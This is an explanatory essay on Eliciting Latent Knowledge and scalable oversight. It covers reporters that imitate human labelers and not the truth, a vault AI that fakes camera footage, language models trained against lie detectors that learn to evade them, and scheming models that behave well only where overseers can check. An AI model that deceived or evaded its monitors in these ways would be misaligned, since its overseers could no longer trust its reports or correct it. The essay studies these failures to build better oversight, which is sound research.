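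By that test, the 2021 report gives good support for calling ELK generalization work. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues suggest ways to handle label errors. Training could penalize an answer only when a person is sure that another answer is better, or an AI critic could point out how the person might be mistaken. They consider inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well, a more plausible fundamental obstacle. It decides between the two reporters when the labels are perfect. They add that a method biased toward the direct translator would also tolerate some errors, so it makes sense to find out how many before trying to perfect the labels.

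Classifying ELK by what makes it difficult is risky because people can misidentify the difficulty. If someone discovered an easy way to get correct labels for undetectable thefts, the hard part of ELK would turn out to have been labeling. The oversight view is more stable because it classifies ELK by the reporter's purpose, which this discovery would not change.

### What the labels reward

The generalization view also needs an account of what counts as generalizing correctly. Suppose a reporter is trained only on people's answers to questions about videos, and for a new video it outputs what people would say. By the usual standard of machine learning it has done very well, and Christiano and colleagues concede that such a human simulator is "in some sense the correct way to produce labels". They also cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who expected that a sufficiently powerful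 learner's best explanation of the labels would always include the person who gave them. If Yudkowsky is right, the reporter has generalized correctly from evaluations that measure the wrong thing, and ELK is an oversight problem again.

The reply is that correct labels don't measure the owner's beliefs rather than the diamond's location, because on an ordinary night the answer "yes" matches both. Similarly, if a child's geography teacher has never yet been wrong, no test that the teacher grades will show whether the child is learning geography or learning to predict the teacher's answers. The human simulator counts as a failure to generalize only relative to what the owner wanted, but the same is true of many failures that nobody would blame on the labels.

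The objection is stronger when the labels contain mistakes, and its strength depends on the number of mistakes. Suppose a training method favors the direct translator by 1,000 bits, and each mistaken label reduces that advantage by 10 bits because the human simulator copies the mistake. Correct labels affect both reporters equally, so a hundred mistakes cancel the advantage, whether they are spread over a thousand labels or a billion. If the owner keeps collecting data with the same error rate, training will eventually favor the human simulator however large the initial advantage was, and the owner would do best to spend money on checking labels. If the mistakes stay well below a hundred, more checking helps very little, and the result depends on whether anyone can build a training method with that advantage.

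## The view that generalization serves oversight

Someone can accept that a reporter is hard to build because of generalization and still want it for oversight. On this view, ELK is a generalization step inside an oversight scheme. Christiano and Jonathan Uesato worked out an early version of the idea in 2021, in the comments under *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*. Christiano had proposed the French experiment there, and Uesato was the commenter who was more than 80 percent confident that it would fail. Uesato's half of the discussion also appears in *All of Jonathan Uesato's Comments + Replies*.

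### Two kinds of optimism

Uesato distinguished two reasons for hope. "Optimism about generalization" is the belief that people can train AI on easy decisions and then apply it directly to important ones they can't supervise. "Optimism about scalable oversight" is the belief that few decisions, if any, will be too hard for people to supervise with the right help. AI systems trained on questions that people can check might provide this help by summarizing the arguments on both sides of a hard question, producing scientific findings that people can evaluate, or guiding someone through a series of smaller questions.

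Uesato held the second belief and doubted the first. A failure in French would therefore be evidence against generalization but would not lower his hopes for oversight. Christiano agreed.

But Christiano thought oversight would be inadequate in some cases, and he wanted an approach that would keep working however capable AI became. He suggested relying on generalization where people expect it to work and then using "the facts-that-generalize as an input into supervision". For example, if an AI could answer empirical questions about the present, people could use its answers in debate or amplification.

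This arrangement relies on his view that honest reports are more likely to generalize than good decisions. The AI only has to keep reporting honestly in new situations, and the overseers still decide how to act on its reports.

### From the reporter to the reward

In the vault, the whole scheme would go as follows:

1. People label questions about nights they can understand.
2. Developers train a reporter on those labels.
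3. The vault's AI proposes a plan whose result nobody can check, and the overseers ask the reporter about it.
4. The answers become evidence. Either side in a debate can cite them, and in amplification the reporter can handle the factual parts of "Is this a good plan?"
5. The overseers score the plan, and training rewards the vault's AI accordingly.

The reporter generalizes from labeled to unlabeled questions between steps 2 and 3, and any mistake it makes there affects everything that follows. Suppose the AI proposes 1,000 plans, of which 900 let a thief take the diamond in full view, 90 fake the camera picture and 10 protect the diamond. Overseers who rely on the video approve 100 plans, and only 10 of those are good. With a direct translator, they would approve only the 10 good plans. A reporter that catches 80 percent of the fakes lets 18 through, so a little over a third of the approved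 plans are good. A human simulator catches none of the fakes, so only a tenth of the approved plans are good, the same as with the video alone.

Debate can correct the reporter's mistakes when they are scattered, because an honest debater can ask related questions, such as whether the camera's signal comes from the room, and point out a contradiction. But a human simulator answers every question as the viewer would, and the viewer has a consistent false picture of the night. Cross-examination therefore finds no contradiction, and the judge may end up more confident than if they had only seen the video.

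The 18 fakes get the same reward as the 10 good plans. If faking a picture is easier than stopping a thief, training will lead the AI to propose more of the fakes that the reporter misses. The reporter's accuracy on the first 1,000 plans is a poor guide to its accuracy on the next 1,000.

Researchers have studied this feedback in language models, using lie detectors in place of the reporter. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) describes Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors, a method that runs a detector while people label training data and sends suspicious responses for closer review. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) tested how such training affects a model, using 65,000 examples that pair a truthful response with a deceptive one.

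The outcome depended on how freely the model could explore. Under GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains the model on answers it generates itself, the model could learn to evade the detector, with deception rates above 85 percent. GRPO produced honest models if the detector caught a large enough share of lies, or if training kept the model close enough to its original behavior. DPO, which trains the model on a fixed set of responses, kept deception below 25 percent at realistic detection rates.

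A reporter can therefore make some mistakes and still provide useful supervision, but how many are tolerable depends on how hard the other system searches for them. The experimenters could also measure how well their detector worked because they knew which responses were lies, whereas the vault's owner has no list of undetectable thefts to check a reporter against.

### Checking whether the answers fit together

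Overseers who can't verify a hard answer can still check whether it is consistent with other answers. Christiano had included training for plausibility in the French experiment, and he also wanted to try stricter tests, such as asking about one construction in several contexts and comparing the replies.

Uesato was wary of this. He thought that if honesty did not generalize by itself, the checks would train the model to sound right, making its answers much more plausible but only somewhat more accurate. The remaining errors would be harder to spot.

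Christiano replied that each further check eliminates more of the bad ways to answer, until only policies that could pass any number of checks are left. He pictured these as isolated points in a huge space of possible policies, though he admitted that this was too optimistic. Uesato didn't think they would be isolated, because a completely honest policy would pass the checks, but a coherent policy that was often wrong would pass them too, as would policies with every degree of accuracy in between. Christiano doubted that a model could stay coherent so easily, since it would basically have to understand what the words mean to people.

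The human simulator is a problem for Christiano's reply because it has an accurate model of what words mean to people, is as coherent as the person it imitates, and is wrong on exactly the questions the overseers need help with. Coherence checks could therefore eliminate many other reporters without eliminating the human simulator.

Christiano also compared these checks to amplification. If the answers to the smaller questions are correct and completely determine the larger answer, a consistency check guarantees that the larger answer is correct too. For example, if the diamond was on its pedestal at midnight and nothing moved it before six, the only consistent answer is that it was still there at six. He conceded that training could instead change the smaller answers to fit a wrong larger one. Uesato accepted the logic but thought the smaller answers rarely determined the larger one in practice.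 For instance, the diamond could be fake even if the door stayed shut and the camera works.

Uesato and Christiano also interpreted the existing evidence differently. Uesato put the chance that plausibility training alone would work at under 1 percent, citing attempts to train summarizers with less careful raters. Christiano answered that careless raters are careless about coherence too, and that nobody in those experiments had asked several questions about one text and checked that the answers agreed. Uesato granted that nobody had "really tried", but he still counted the many failures of people who had sort of tried as evidence.

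Near the end of the discussion, Christiano said his best hope was still imitative generalization, which trains a reference manual for people to use. He added that, on closer inspection, this method also depended on generalization. A manual containing only the instruction "use this neural net" would produce good predictions on the training data, and the reason to reject it is that it generalizes poorly.

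### Mixing stronger overseers with better generalization

Christiano's scheme generalizes first and supervises afterwards. Radhakrishnan and colleagues, who regard the two approaches as one research direction, gave two examples of protocols that supervise first and then generalize.

In one approach, a person asks a language model to criticize two of its responses, then picks the better one and records how confident they are. Developers then train a reward model to predict these choices. They can train it only on the comparisons the person was confident about, or train it on all of them and add a term to the training objective that encourages confident predictions. The criticism improves the labels, and the training method is meant to help the reward model do better than the labels.

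The other protocol starts with a person, *H*, who breaks a task into parts and delegates them to a weak language model, *W*. Radhakrishnan and colleagues call this system Amp(*H*, *W*), for "amplified". Developers train a stronger model, *S*, to imitate Amp(*H*, *W*). They add noise to the labels, hoping that *S* will learn something more robust than how to simulate that system.

A model that simulates Amp(*H*, *W*) is a human simulator, but the human it simulates has had help. It isn't obvious that noise would discourage this, since no policy, honest or not, can predict random noise. Noise might help by masking small, regular mistakes in the labels that *S* would otherwise learn to copy.

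Radhakrishnan and colleagues also questioned the usual assumption that training must generalize from easy tasks to hard ones, since people can evaluate some hard tasks too. Designing secure cryptographic protocols, for example, may be as hard as alignment research, and people may be better at judging the results only because they have put more work into the subject. Developers could therefore train AI with strong supervision on hard tasks in well-understood fields, and rely on it to generalize to another field rather than to harder tasks. Radhakrishnan and colleagues guessed that this would be easier and would probably be enough to get through most of the early challenges with very powerful AI, but they still expected generalization to harder tasks to become necessary at some point.

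A reporter might be trained on films of stage magic. A trick fools the viewer, but the magician can say where the coin went, so the labels are right even where the viewer is wrong. The developers would then be betting that a reporter trained to answer honestly about coins would also answer honestly about diamonds.

Relying on a model to generalize from fields people can check to fields they can't is dangerous if the model is deliberately trying to defeat its overseers, because it can probably tell the two apart and behave well only where people can check. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed evaluating every oversight protocol in two ways. For models that are not scheming, researchers would withhold the correct answers in some field, use every other means to train a model to do well there, and then grade it against those answers. For scheming models, a red team would build copies of the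 model that try to sabotage the protocol, and the protocol would have to work despite them.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues did not see how to gain much confidence in weak-to-strong techniques under the second test, although they thought the test was probably too harsh. Someone who replied to their post expected that no weak-to-strong technique could pass it, but that some oversight techniques could. If that is right, combining the two approaches will not make them equally trustworthy, and a hybrid protocol will be only as safe as its generalization step.

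### Looking for the normal reason

ARC turned to a different way of getting information out of the predictor, which was to find out *why* it expects the camera to show a diamond. Christiano described this work, which he did with Mark Xu, in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022).

The method begins with a set of nights on which the diamond appears safe and is safe. The appearance is a very specific pattern, with millions of pixels, several cameras that agree, and a stone that looks the same from one frame to the next. Something about the network's weights and inputs must produce this pattern, and the method requires an explanation of how. On a new night, it tests whether that explanation still applies.

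Perhaps the picture of the diamond is normally stable because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same, but the reason is now that the robber copied the diamond's appearance. The usual explanation no longer applies, so the owner gets a warning even though no one has ever labeled a theft of this kind.

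Since a real network will have many reasons for expecting to see a diamond, Christiano proposed a cautious rule for sorting them. The rule uses a small number, *ε*, that is larger than the probability of tampering on the training nights. A set of reasons is "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − *ε* of the cases in which the diamond appears safe. The rule flags any new night that at least one plausibly good set fails to explain.

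Suppose the diamond appears safe for one of three reasons: no thief came (97 percent of the time), the lock stopped a thief (2.99 percent), or someone tampered with the camera (0.01 percent). If *ε* is 0.1 percent, a plausibly good set must account for at least 99.9 percent of cases. The absence of thieves and the lock together account for 99.99 percent, so they form such a set. That set doesn't explain a night of tampering, so the method flags that night. No set that omits the lock reaches 99.9 percent, so the method doesn't flag a night when the lock stops a thief.

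The rule also flags nights when the vault stops a thief in a clever way that never came up in training. This is a mistake, because the rule can't tell a new defense from a hacked camera. If the training nights included no robbery attempts, it might flag every successful defense.

Christiano's tentative remedy was to add a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When the diamond is safe, that single fact explains both the camera image and the weight on the plate, however the diamond was kept safe. A robber who takes the diamond has to produce both readings some other way. The method would therefore look for the common cause that normally produces both readings. He put the details aside until ARC had a better account of what an explanation is.

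ELK requires the right answer even in unusual situations, but for some other purposes false alarms are tolerable. A developer worried about an AI that behaves well only in training could use the same kind of test, checking whether the model is working in the familiar way and having people examine the cases where it doesn't seem to be. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tried this with current models, using their internal features to flag training signals for people to investigate or discard. The detectors separated normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks but not all.

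### Turning a prediction into a loss

Christiano's 2026 plan for ARC is broadly similar. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes finding mechanistic explanations for a network's behavior in training, using them to predict how the network will generalize, and using those predictions to define a better loss function, the score that training is designed to reduce.

Developers who want to shape generalization usually measure the loss on training data, then adjust factors such as the architecture or data order and hope that good behavior carries over. Christiano wrote in the comments that ARC wants a loss that also accounts for how the model would behave in situations nobody can stage in a lab. He accepted that this still counts as understanding and shaping generalization. But the prediction about generalization would also be the evaluation used to train the model, so the plan is oversight work when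 judged by what it delivers.

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC researcher Mike Winer describes how ARC's tools would detect structure in a network as training adds it, and use that structure to improve an estimator of the network's behavior. Given a description of the inputs the model will receive, the estimator would calculate something like the probability of a catastrophic failure, and training would push that estimate down. The tools have to track the network during training because the finished weights might be unreadable. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that no one with realistic computing power could learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs.

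The estimator must never assume that unexamined behavior resembles examined behavior. Winer illustrates this with the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If someone checks 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to 200, ordinary sampling gives 200/1,000, or 0.2. Winer's estimator presumes that the two scores are equally common and that one number's score carries no information about another's, so it counts only the scores it has checked and gives 200/2³⁰, or about 0.0000002. If this estimate is badly wrong, ARC expects there to be a structural reason, which someone could give the estimator as advice.

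The human simulator has a perfect record on nights the owner understands. Anyone who extrapolates from that sample will also trust the simulator on the night of an undetectable theft. An estimator that worked from the reporter's mechanism would have no reason to trust it that night.

ARC is a long way from doing this. It has an algorithm that estimates the average output of simple networks with random weights more efficiently than sampling does, but Christiano says ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks. The plan requires that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely, and that such explanations are not much harder to find than the behavior itself, which he gives a "less than 50-50" chance. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He considers the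 work worth pursuing because he sees a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman.

Even if the estimator worked, people would have to ask it the right question. Christiano suggests asking how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. The estimate should jump when a model tries to seize control, unless no investigation would notice the attempt. He would then ask what people would find if they shut down all the AI systems and investigated at the most revealing moment. This would be a large improvement, but he calls it far from bulletproof. At some point, the loss would have to refer to the causes of what people observe, not just to the observations.

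Mechanistic anomaly detection was supposed to do that. Winer now lists it as an optional part of the plan and says it is mostly set aside, because nobody has managed to state the hope behind it as a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He considers the choice of what to reward the most neglected part of the agenda, including how to reward an AI for making the world good rather than for making its user think it is good. ARC is working first on predicting what a network will do, and has put off the harder task of making predictions about the diamond itself rather than the picture of it.

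## Whether better labels can separate the two reporters

ARC looked for a solution in the training data before it turned to explanations of a network's behavior. If someone could label the undetectable theft correctly, training would favor the direct translator. The oversight view would then be correct, because stronger oversight alone would produce an honest reporter.

Christiano and colleagues tried three ways of getting such labels and judged that all three failed. What we can conclude from this depends partly on how they decided that a method had failed.

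### Builder and breaker

They describe their research as a game between a builder, who proposes training methods, and a breaker, who looks for ways they could go wrong. A round goes like this:

1. The builder proposes a training method.
2. The breaker describes a case in which it might fail, including how the predictor works inside and how the people labeling the data reason.
3. The builder says which reporter the method should produce in that case.
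4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that it could produce instead.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's case is implausible, for example by asking for more details and finding a contradiction in them.

The breaker has to find another case if the builder's argument succeeds; otherwise, the builder has to find another method. The argument about the two Bayes nets was one round of this game, and the breaker won that round with the human simulator.

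The breaker must show a clear failure, in which the model understands the question but gives a plainly wrong answer despite having the information to answer correctly. A human simulator fails this way after an undetectable theft.

But the breaker doesn't have to show that the case is likely. A builder might ask whether people could have discovered some fact by running an experiment or studying the predictor's mistakes. The breaker can keep answering "no" until the builder shows that the answers contradict each other. So a win for the breaker means that nobody has ruled out a failure, not that a real system would fail.

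Christiano and colleagues set this standard because they fear that methods suited to human-level AI could stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to find new ones. It also lets them test many ideas on paper in the time it would take to run one experiment. But the game can eliminate a method that would have worked on every system anyone ever builds. In 2021 Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that a worst-case solution exists.

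### An operator who knows the trick

The builder's first idea is to change who writes the labels. A trusted person operates the vault's actuators, tries to fool other people who are watching, and then labels the result. When the operator fakes the camera picture and takes the diamond, the label is "no", even though the observers would say "yes, it's there".

This works because it is easier to plan a trick than to spot one. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could find. The operator finds flaws 7, 9 and 42, and builds a plan around flaw 9. An observer finds flaws 12, 17 and 90, sees no sign that anyone has used them, and concludes that the picture is real. A reporter that imitates the observer makes the same mistake and loses points for it.

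The breaker replies with a reporter that still reasons entirely in human concepts, but better than any one person. It checks all hundred flaws, including number 9. The observer could have followed the plan if the operator had explained it, so this reporter can understand all of it.

No reporter could reason perfectly, even within human concepts. If the operator encrypted a message, for example, decrypting it could take impossibly long. The breaker therefore assumes only that the reporter does as well as it can with what the predictor has foreseen. This reporter will miss some tricks, but only those that the predictor also misses. The direct translator gets those wrong too, so no night in the training data favors it.

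Later, the vault's AI finds an attack that depends on a fact about transistors that no human knows. A sequence of operations that looks harmless corrupts the camera's memory. The direct translator reports the theft, while the other reporter checks every explanation a person could think of and answers "yes, it's there".

A reporter that is trained on the operator's labels and predicts the operator's answer would still answer "yes" after this attack. A human operator who entered that sequence would probably have hit on it by accident rather than knowingly carried out an attack, and would be as surprised as the observers. Christiano and colleagues admit that such an accident would be a poor explanation for so unlikely a sequence. But a better explanation might be worse for the owner. For example, someone might have killed the operator, leaving a more intelligent AI to make the decisions.

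### Assistants that do science

If people don't know about the transistors, AI could help them find out. The 2021 report uses "doing science" to mean everything people do to improve their understanding, from reading books to running experiments. AI assistants would do much of this work and explain the results. The operator could then learn the transistor attack, carry it out on the vault and label the theft correctly. A reporter limited to what people knew before would get that label wrong.

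Debate and amplification are possible ways to train such assistants, though both may have serious problems. Christiano and colleagues assume that all these problems are solved and that the assistants are honest and do their best. They think the most severe difficulty remains even then.

The predictor gets its knowledge from gradient descent, which keeps whatever changes improve the predictions, whether or not anyone could follow them. Assisted science only makes changes that people understand. There is no particular reason to expect the two processes to discover the same things at the same cost. The report's example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a more powerful successor might cost far less than training a model that could break down and explain why a given protein folds as it does.

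ARC wants a solution that needs only a little more computation than training the predictor. Suppose the predictor costs $100 million to train and the developers can spend another $10 million on honesty. If teaching people everything the predictor has learned would take $5 billion of assisted science, they will learn only a small part of it. A bad reporter can then survive training by giving the best answers that can be inferred from everything people could learn for $10 million. Its answers match every label, but it misses any attack that depends on what people could not learn within that budget.

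In *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* (2022), Evan Murphy pointed out that this is the report's only counterexample to debate and amplification (IDA is a form of amplification). Murphy had expected the report to question whether these methods were robust. He found it hard to imagine that cost would matter much in the vault story, since someone with one very valuable diamond might well pay the $5 billion. The report leaves out the other objections because it assumes they don't apply. Murphy guessed that the authors care about cost because it matters in the real world, and the report supports this. If AI systems that choose incomprehensible plans turn out to be very effective, someone may deploy them despite the danger, and a safe alternative that costs fifty times as much will not remove the temptation.

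This counterexample therefore gives the oversight view considerable support. If the budget were unlimited and assisted science could eventually discover everything the predictor knows, the human simulator and the direct translator would give the same answer every night. Oversight would then solve the problem without separating the two reporters, because it would not matter which one training produced.

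### Adopting the best model

The builder's third idea is to let people benefit from gradient descent too. The reference manual in imitative generalization is here a change to the human's own model of the world. Let *z* be a proposed change, *x*ᵢ the start of a video and the actions that follow, and *y*ᵢ the rest of that video. The search looks for the *z* with the highest score:

score(*z*) = log *P*(*z*) + Σᵢ log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, *z*)

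The first term measures how plausible people find the change, and the second measures how well they would predict the videos if they accepted it. Nobody could ask people about every candidate change, so the search uses a model trained to imitate how a person with AI assistants would predict the videos after making a given change.

Suppose people give one manual a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right and a second, stranger manual a 1 in 1,000,000 chance, but each video is twice as probable under the stranger manual as under the first. After ten videos the two manuals are about equally probable, because ten doublings multiply to about 1,000. After twenty, the stranger manual is about 1,000 times as probable as the first.

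If the search works, people get the best model they can find within the computing budget, rather than the best one they can find through assisted science. They use it to operate the vault and label the results. The reporter that survived the previous attempt now fails, because these labels cover thefts that assisted science could not have explained.

The builder hopes that the winning manual will add facts about transistors and keep concepts like "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. But the model that predicts best might not contain those concepts. People will find familiar ideas more plausible, but a long enough run of videos can outweigh any fixed preference, as it did for the stranger manual. People could then use the model to predict what the camera will show, but not to say where the diamond is. The new model could also keep the word "diamond" but change what it refers to. That might be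 worse, because people who didn't notice would write wrong labels with confidence.

This is the ontology mismatch at the center of the 2021 report. The usual example is an AI that thinks in atoms. Christiano and colleagues find the example useful but don't expect it to happen, and they think assisted science would handle it unusually well. The mismatch could also run in the other direction, with an AI that forecasts history from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread, without ever representing what any individual person wants or believes.

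They worried most about messy mismatches, in which the AI's concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level than people's and may not look like concepts at all. They wrote that researchers could recognize some structures and computations inside large language models, but not many others. They thought these models might mostly use human concepts that nobody had found yet, and that models might also become harder to understand as they reached and passed human abilities.

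A model that works in unfamiliar ways might still be easier to understand than to discover. Christiano and colleagues imagine that aliens are simulating our universe and hand us the code, with a computer that can run it and show us videos of ourselves. Discovering the program's rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but matching parts of the running program to familiar things might take only a few years, and the right match might be obvious once someone found it. The researchers were not satisfied with that hope because they couldn't say how people would recognize the right match for any model the breaker might give them. People would still have a model that predicts well, a set of labeled nights, and more than one reporter that fits them.

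Christiano and colleagues concluded that better labels are not enough, and that training also needs a regularizer or some other inductive bias toward the direct translator. All three failures occur because a reporter that predicts what the labeler would write, given the same knowledge and help, will fit every label, whoever the labeler is. Better labelers reduce the number of nights on which that reporter is wrong, but they eliminate the danger only if they know everything relevant that the predictor knows.

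This is an argument from cases, not a formal impossibility result, and the game might have ended only because the builder ran out of ideas. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) soon invited outsiders to take the builder's side and received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results* (2022). It awarded 32 prizes and 24 honorable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. Some entries contained ideas new to ARC's researchers, but most explored approaches they had already considered. That makes it less likely that they had overlooked a simple fix for the labels.

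### Many readings of one network

So far, each bad reporter has imitated a person. Logic suggests that labels could also fail to rule out reporters that imitate nobody.

A logician might think of the labels as sentences, such as "The diamond is on the pedestal", and of the reporter as a dictionary that matches each word to something inside the predictor. Training is a search for a dictionary that makes the labels true. The intended dictionary matches "diamond" to whatever the predictor uses to represent the diamond, but other dictionaries may also make all the labels true.

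Some reporters will match people's labels by luck. Suppose people label 20 nights "yes" or "no", and the predictor contains a million unrelated features that are each on or off at random. The chance that a given feature matches all 20 labels is about one in a million, so we should expect about one match. A reporter could also use pairs of features, answering "yes" when exactly one of the two is on. Of the roughly 500 billion pairs, nearly half a million would match. With 60 labels, almost certainly no single feature or pair would match by luck.

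More labels don't help distinguish two things that occur together for a reason rather than by chance. The reporter might match "diamond" to the predictor's representation of any object on the pedestal with the right shape and sparkle. It would answer correctly every night until someone left a good fake. This reporter relies on the predictor's own conclusions rather than on what people would believe, but it reports whether the object looks like a diamond, not whether it is one. An operator who planted a fake and labeled it could expose the wrong match, but only because the operator knew that the stone was a fake. To rule out any wrong match, someone must correctly label a night on which it gives the wrong answer.

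In principle the problem is worse, because a flexible enough reporter could find a way to translate the predictor's parameters that made whatever the teacher had said true. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about objects, is true under some interpretation. Logicians can construct such an interpretation from almost any supply of symbols, and a predictor with billions of parameters provides a large supply.

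Real reporters have limited capacity, though, and a dictionary made up to fit a list of answers would probably be complicated and fail on new questions. The more extreme versions of this objection are therefore unlikely in practice. But this reply depends on training favoring simple, stable dictionaries, and that inductive bias doesn't come from the labels.

Someone might hope that perfect information about the world would settle what the words should mean. In *ELK Thought Dump* (2022), Abram Demski compares people training a reporter with the "radical interpreter", an imaginary figure from philosophy who knows everything needed to work out what a language means but doesn't yet understand it. A radical interpreter would know the physical truth about the vault if it were needed, while people training a reporter don't have access to it.

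Even labels from someone who knew the whole truth about the vault would sometimes penalize the direct translator. Suppose the operator hides a theft so well that the predictor misses it too. The correct label is "no", but the direct translator repeats the predictor's mistake and answers "yes", so training counts its answer as wrong. Christiano and colleagues mention this problem when they discuss the operator's labels. A correct label records where the diamond is, whereas the reporter is supposed to say where the predictor has inferred it is, and these can differ whenever the predictor is wrong.

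People could instead label the predictor's internals, as interpretability researchers do. This would be fairly easy if a single neuron tracked the diamond. Researchers would have to check that the neuron didn't track whether a *person* thinks the diamond is there, perhaps by looking at how it relates to other neurons. But "diamond" may correspond to a very complicated function of many neurons. Christiano and colleagues warn that researchers could then easily produce an interpretation with the structure they are looking for, even if the predictor lacks that structure. Researchers would need rules for choosing between interpretations, such as checking whether they are consistent with each other. Christiano and colleagues argue that these rules are essentially regularizers.

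### Labels for the systems people build

Developers need an honest reporter only for the model they are working with, which may have an ordinary concept of a diamond, so they don't have to win the breaker's game. Christiano and colleagues mention people who expect honesty to generalize, and also optimists who hope to use only weaker AI systems, trained on tasks that people can follow piece by piece, until those systems can help find a better solution.

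The report also explains why problems might appear later in practice than in theory. A real network is probably a mixture of many methods rather than one enormous model of the world. As a caricature, an approach that fails once a tidy Bayes net has a billion parameters might keep working on a messy network until it has a trillion.

If they suddenly had to make a powerful AI safe, Christiano and colleagues would use much of what the breaker had rejected. They would collect labels from different people, who might make different mistakes, along with a small set checked with extreme care. They would push debate and amplification as far as possible. They would also use deliberately tricky nights, which they thought might have a good chance of catching many bad reporters, and hide some of the labeled data from the predictor so that it couldn't be sure how much the evaluators understood.

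They would also train many reporters, varying the data and the regularizers, and reject a plan if any reporter flagged tampering. If five reporters each have an independent 50 percent chance of detecting a hidden theft, at least one will detect it about 97 percent of the time. If each also independently raises a false alarm on 2 percent of good plans, the owner will reject nearly 10 percent of those plans, which may be acceptable.

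The weakness is the assumption that the reporters are independent. When only some people know about a software flaw, reporters trained on different people's labels may differ in whether they miss it. But all five could miss an attack on the transistors if none of the labelers understood it. To get a warning, the owner needs at least one reporter that has learned something other than how to predict its labelers. Varying the labels makes that more likely but can't ensure it. Christiano and colleagues thought the combined strategies might plausibly work for ontology mismatch, but would almost certainly break down for large enough models that run their own internal searches or learning processes.

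Developers can partly test whether their labels are good enough. They could train a reporter on labels from observers who don't know the tricks, then grade it against labels from operators who do. If it caught thefts that had fooled the observers, that would be real evidence that it was reading the predictor rather than imitating them. But it could still be the reporter that checks all hundred software flaws, because every trick in the test would be one that some person understood.

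## What has been proved about correct labels

Christiano and colleagues tried three ways of improving the labels and found a counterexample to each, which leaves open whether another might work. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl and colleagues prove theorems about a simplified version of the problem. They consider two cases separately, one where the training labels contain mistakes that an AI can learn to predict and one where all the training labels are correct.

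### The weather reporter as a diagram

The proofs use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets whose arrows run from causes to effects, with two extra kinds of node. An agent chooses the value of a decision node, and a utility node holds the agent's score. The other nodes, called chance nodes, describe the world.

For the AI that answers questions about weather reports, the chance nodes could be sunshine, temperature, rainfall, wind speed and the question someone asks. An arrow runs from sunshine to temperature because sunshine warms the air. The decision node is the AI's answer. Arrows run into it from the question and the readings for temperature, rainfall and wind speed, which are the only information the AI has. The utility node is 1 if the answer matches the fact the question is about and 0 if it doesn't.

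In this diagram, temperature is observable and sunshine is latent, so the training score can depend on temperature but not on sunshine.

Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a rule that picks a policy, or way of answering, for each version of the environment. The versions have the same variables but different probabilities, as an English summer and a desert winter might. An agent is robustly capable on a set of versions if the policy it picks for each one gets the best possible expected score there.

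They also distinguish truthfulness from honesty. If someone asks about a variable *Y*, the answer *y* is truthful if *Y* really has that value. It is honest if the agent's own model makes no other value more probable. Let *o* be what the agent observes and Pr_A the probability in its model. The answer *y* is honest if, for every possible value *y*′:

Pr_A(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr_A(*Y* = *y*′ | *o*)

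The paper's example is a football referee who judges offside using linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time. When the linesmen make a mistake and the referee repeats it, his decision is honest but not truthful, though nobody in his position could have done better. Another referee has perfect linesmen but ignores them because he believes they have taken bribes. His wrong decisions are also honest, but they come from his false model of the world.

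This definition covers only the agent's best guess. A reporter will answer that the diamond is gone whether it puts the chance of theft at 51 percent or 99 percent. To learn of a 10 percent chance of theft, the owner would have to ask for probabilities, which requires a different definition of honesty.

### When honest answers are true

Developers can't see an AI's beliefs, so they can't directly reward it for stating them, but they can reward true answers to questions they can check. Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which honest answers and true answers are the same. Suppose the agent's observations always settle the value of *Y*, as reports from perfect linesmen settle an offside decision. Then, in suitable environments, the agent's best guess is always correct once its capability is above some level, so its honest policies are exactly its truthful ones.

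The proof relies on a theorem from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024). They showed that if an agent makes good decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its environment, it must have learned an approximately correct causal model of that environment. Their proof recovers the model from the agent's decisions.

Suppose the sun shines on 20 percent of days, and an agent with no readings has to guess whether today is sunny. Its best guess is "no". Now someone mixes in days on which they force the sun to shine, and tells the agent what share of all days these are. The best guess changes to "yes" when forced days exceed 37.5 percent of the total, because the overall chance of sun then passes one half. Anyone who sees the agent switch at 37.5 percent can work out the original 20 percent. With enough changes of this kind, they can reconstruct the diagram,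 including variables the agent never observes.

A slightly imperfect agent switches at slightly the wrong point, so the reconstructed probabilities are slightly wrong. Friedl and colleagues calculate how much these errors can add up. Suppose the agent reasons through three steps that are each certain in reality, and its model assigns each one a probability of at least 0.95. It then assigns the true conclusion a probability of at least 0.86, so its best guess is right. With twenty such steps, the guarantee falls to 0.36, and the best guess could be wrong. A more capable agent makes smaller errors at each step, so for any particular diagram, a capable enough agent is guaranteed to assign the true answer a probability above one half.

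The theorem holds for "almost all" environments, except those where an exact coincidence in the probabilities hides a cause. It also requires that the agent's decision not affect the facts that its score depends on. A weather reporter meets this condition because its answers don't change the weather, but the AI that operates the vault does not.

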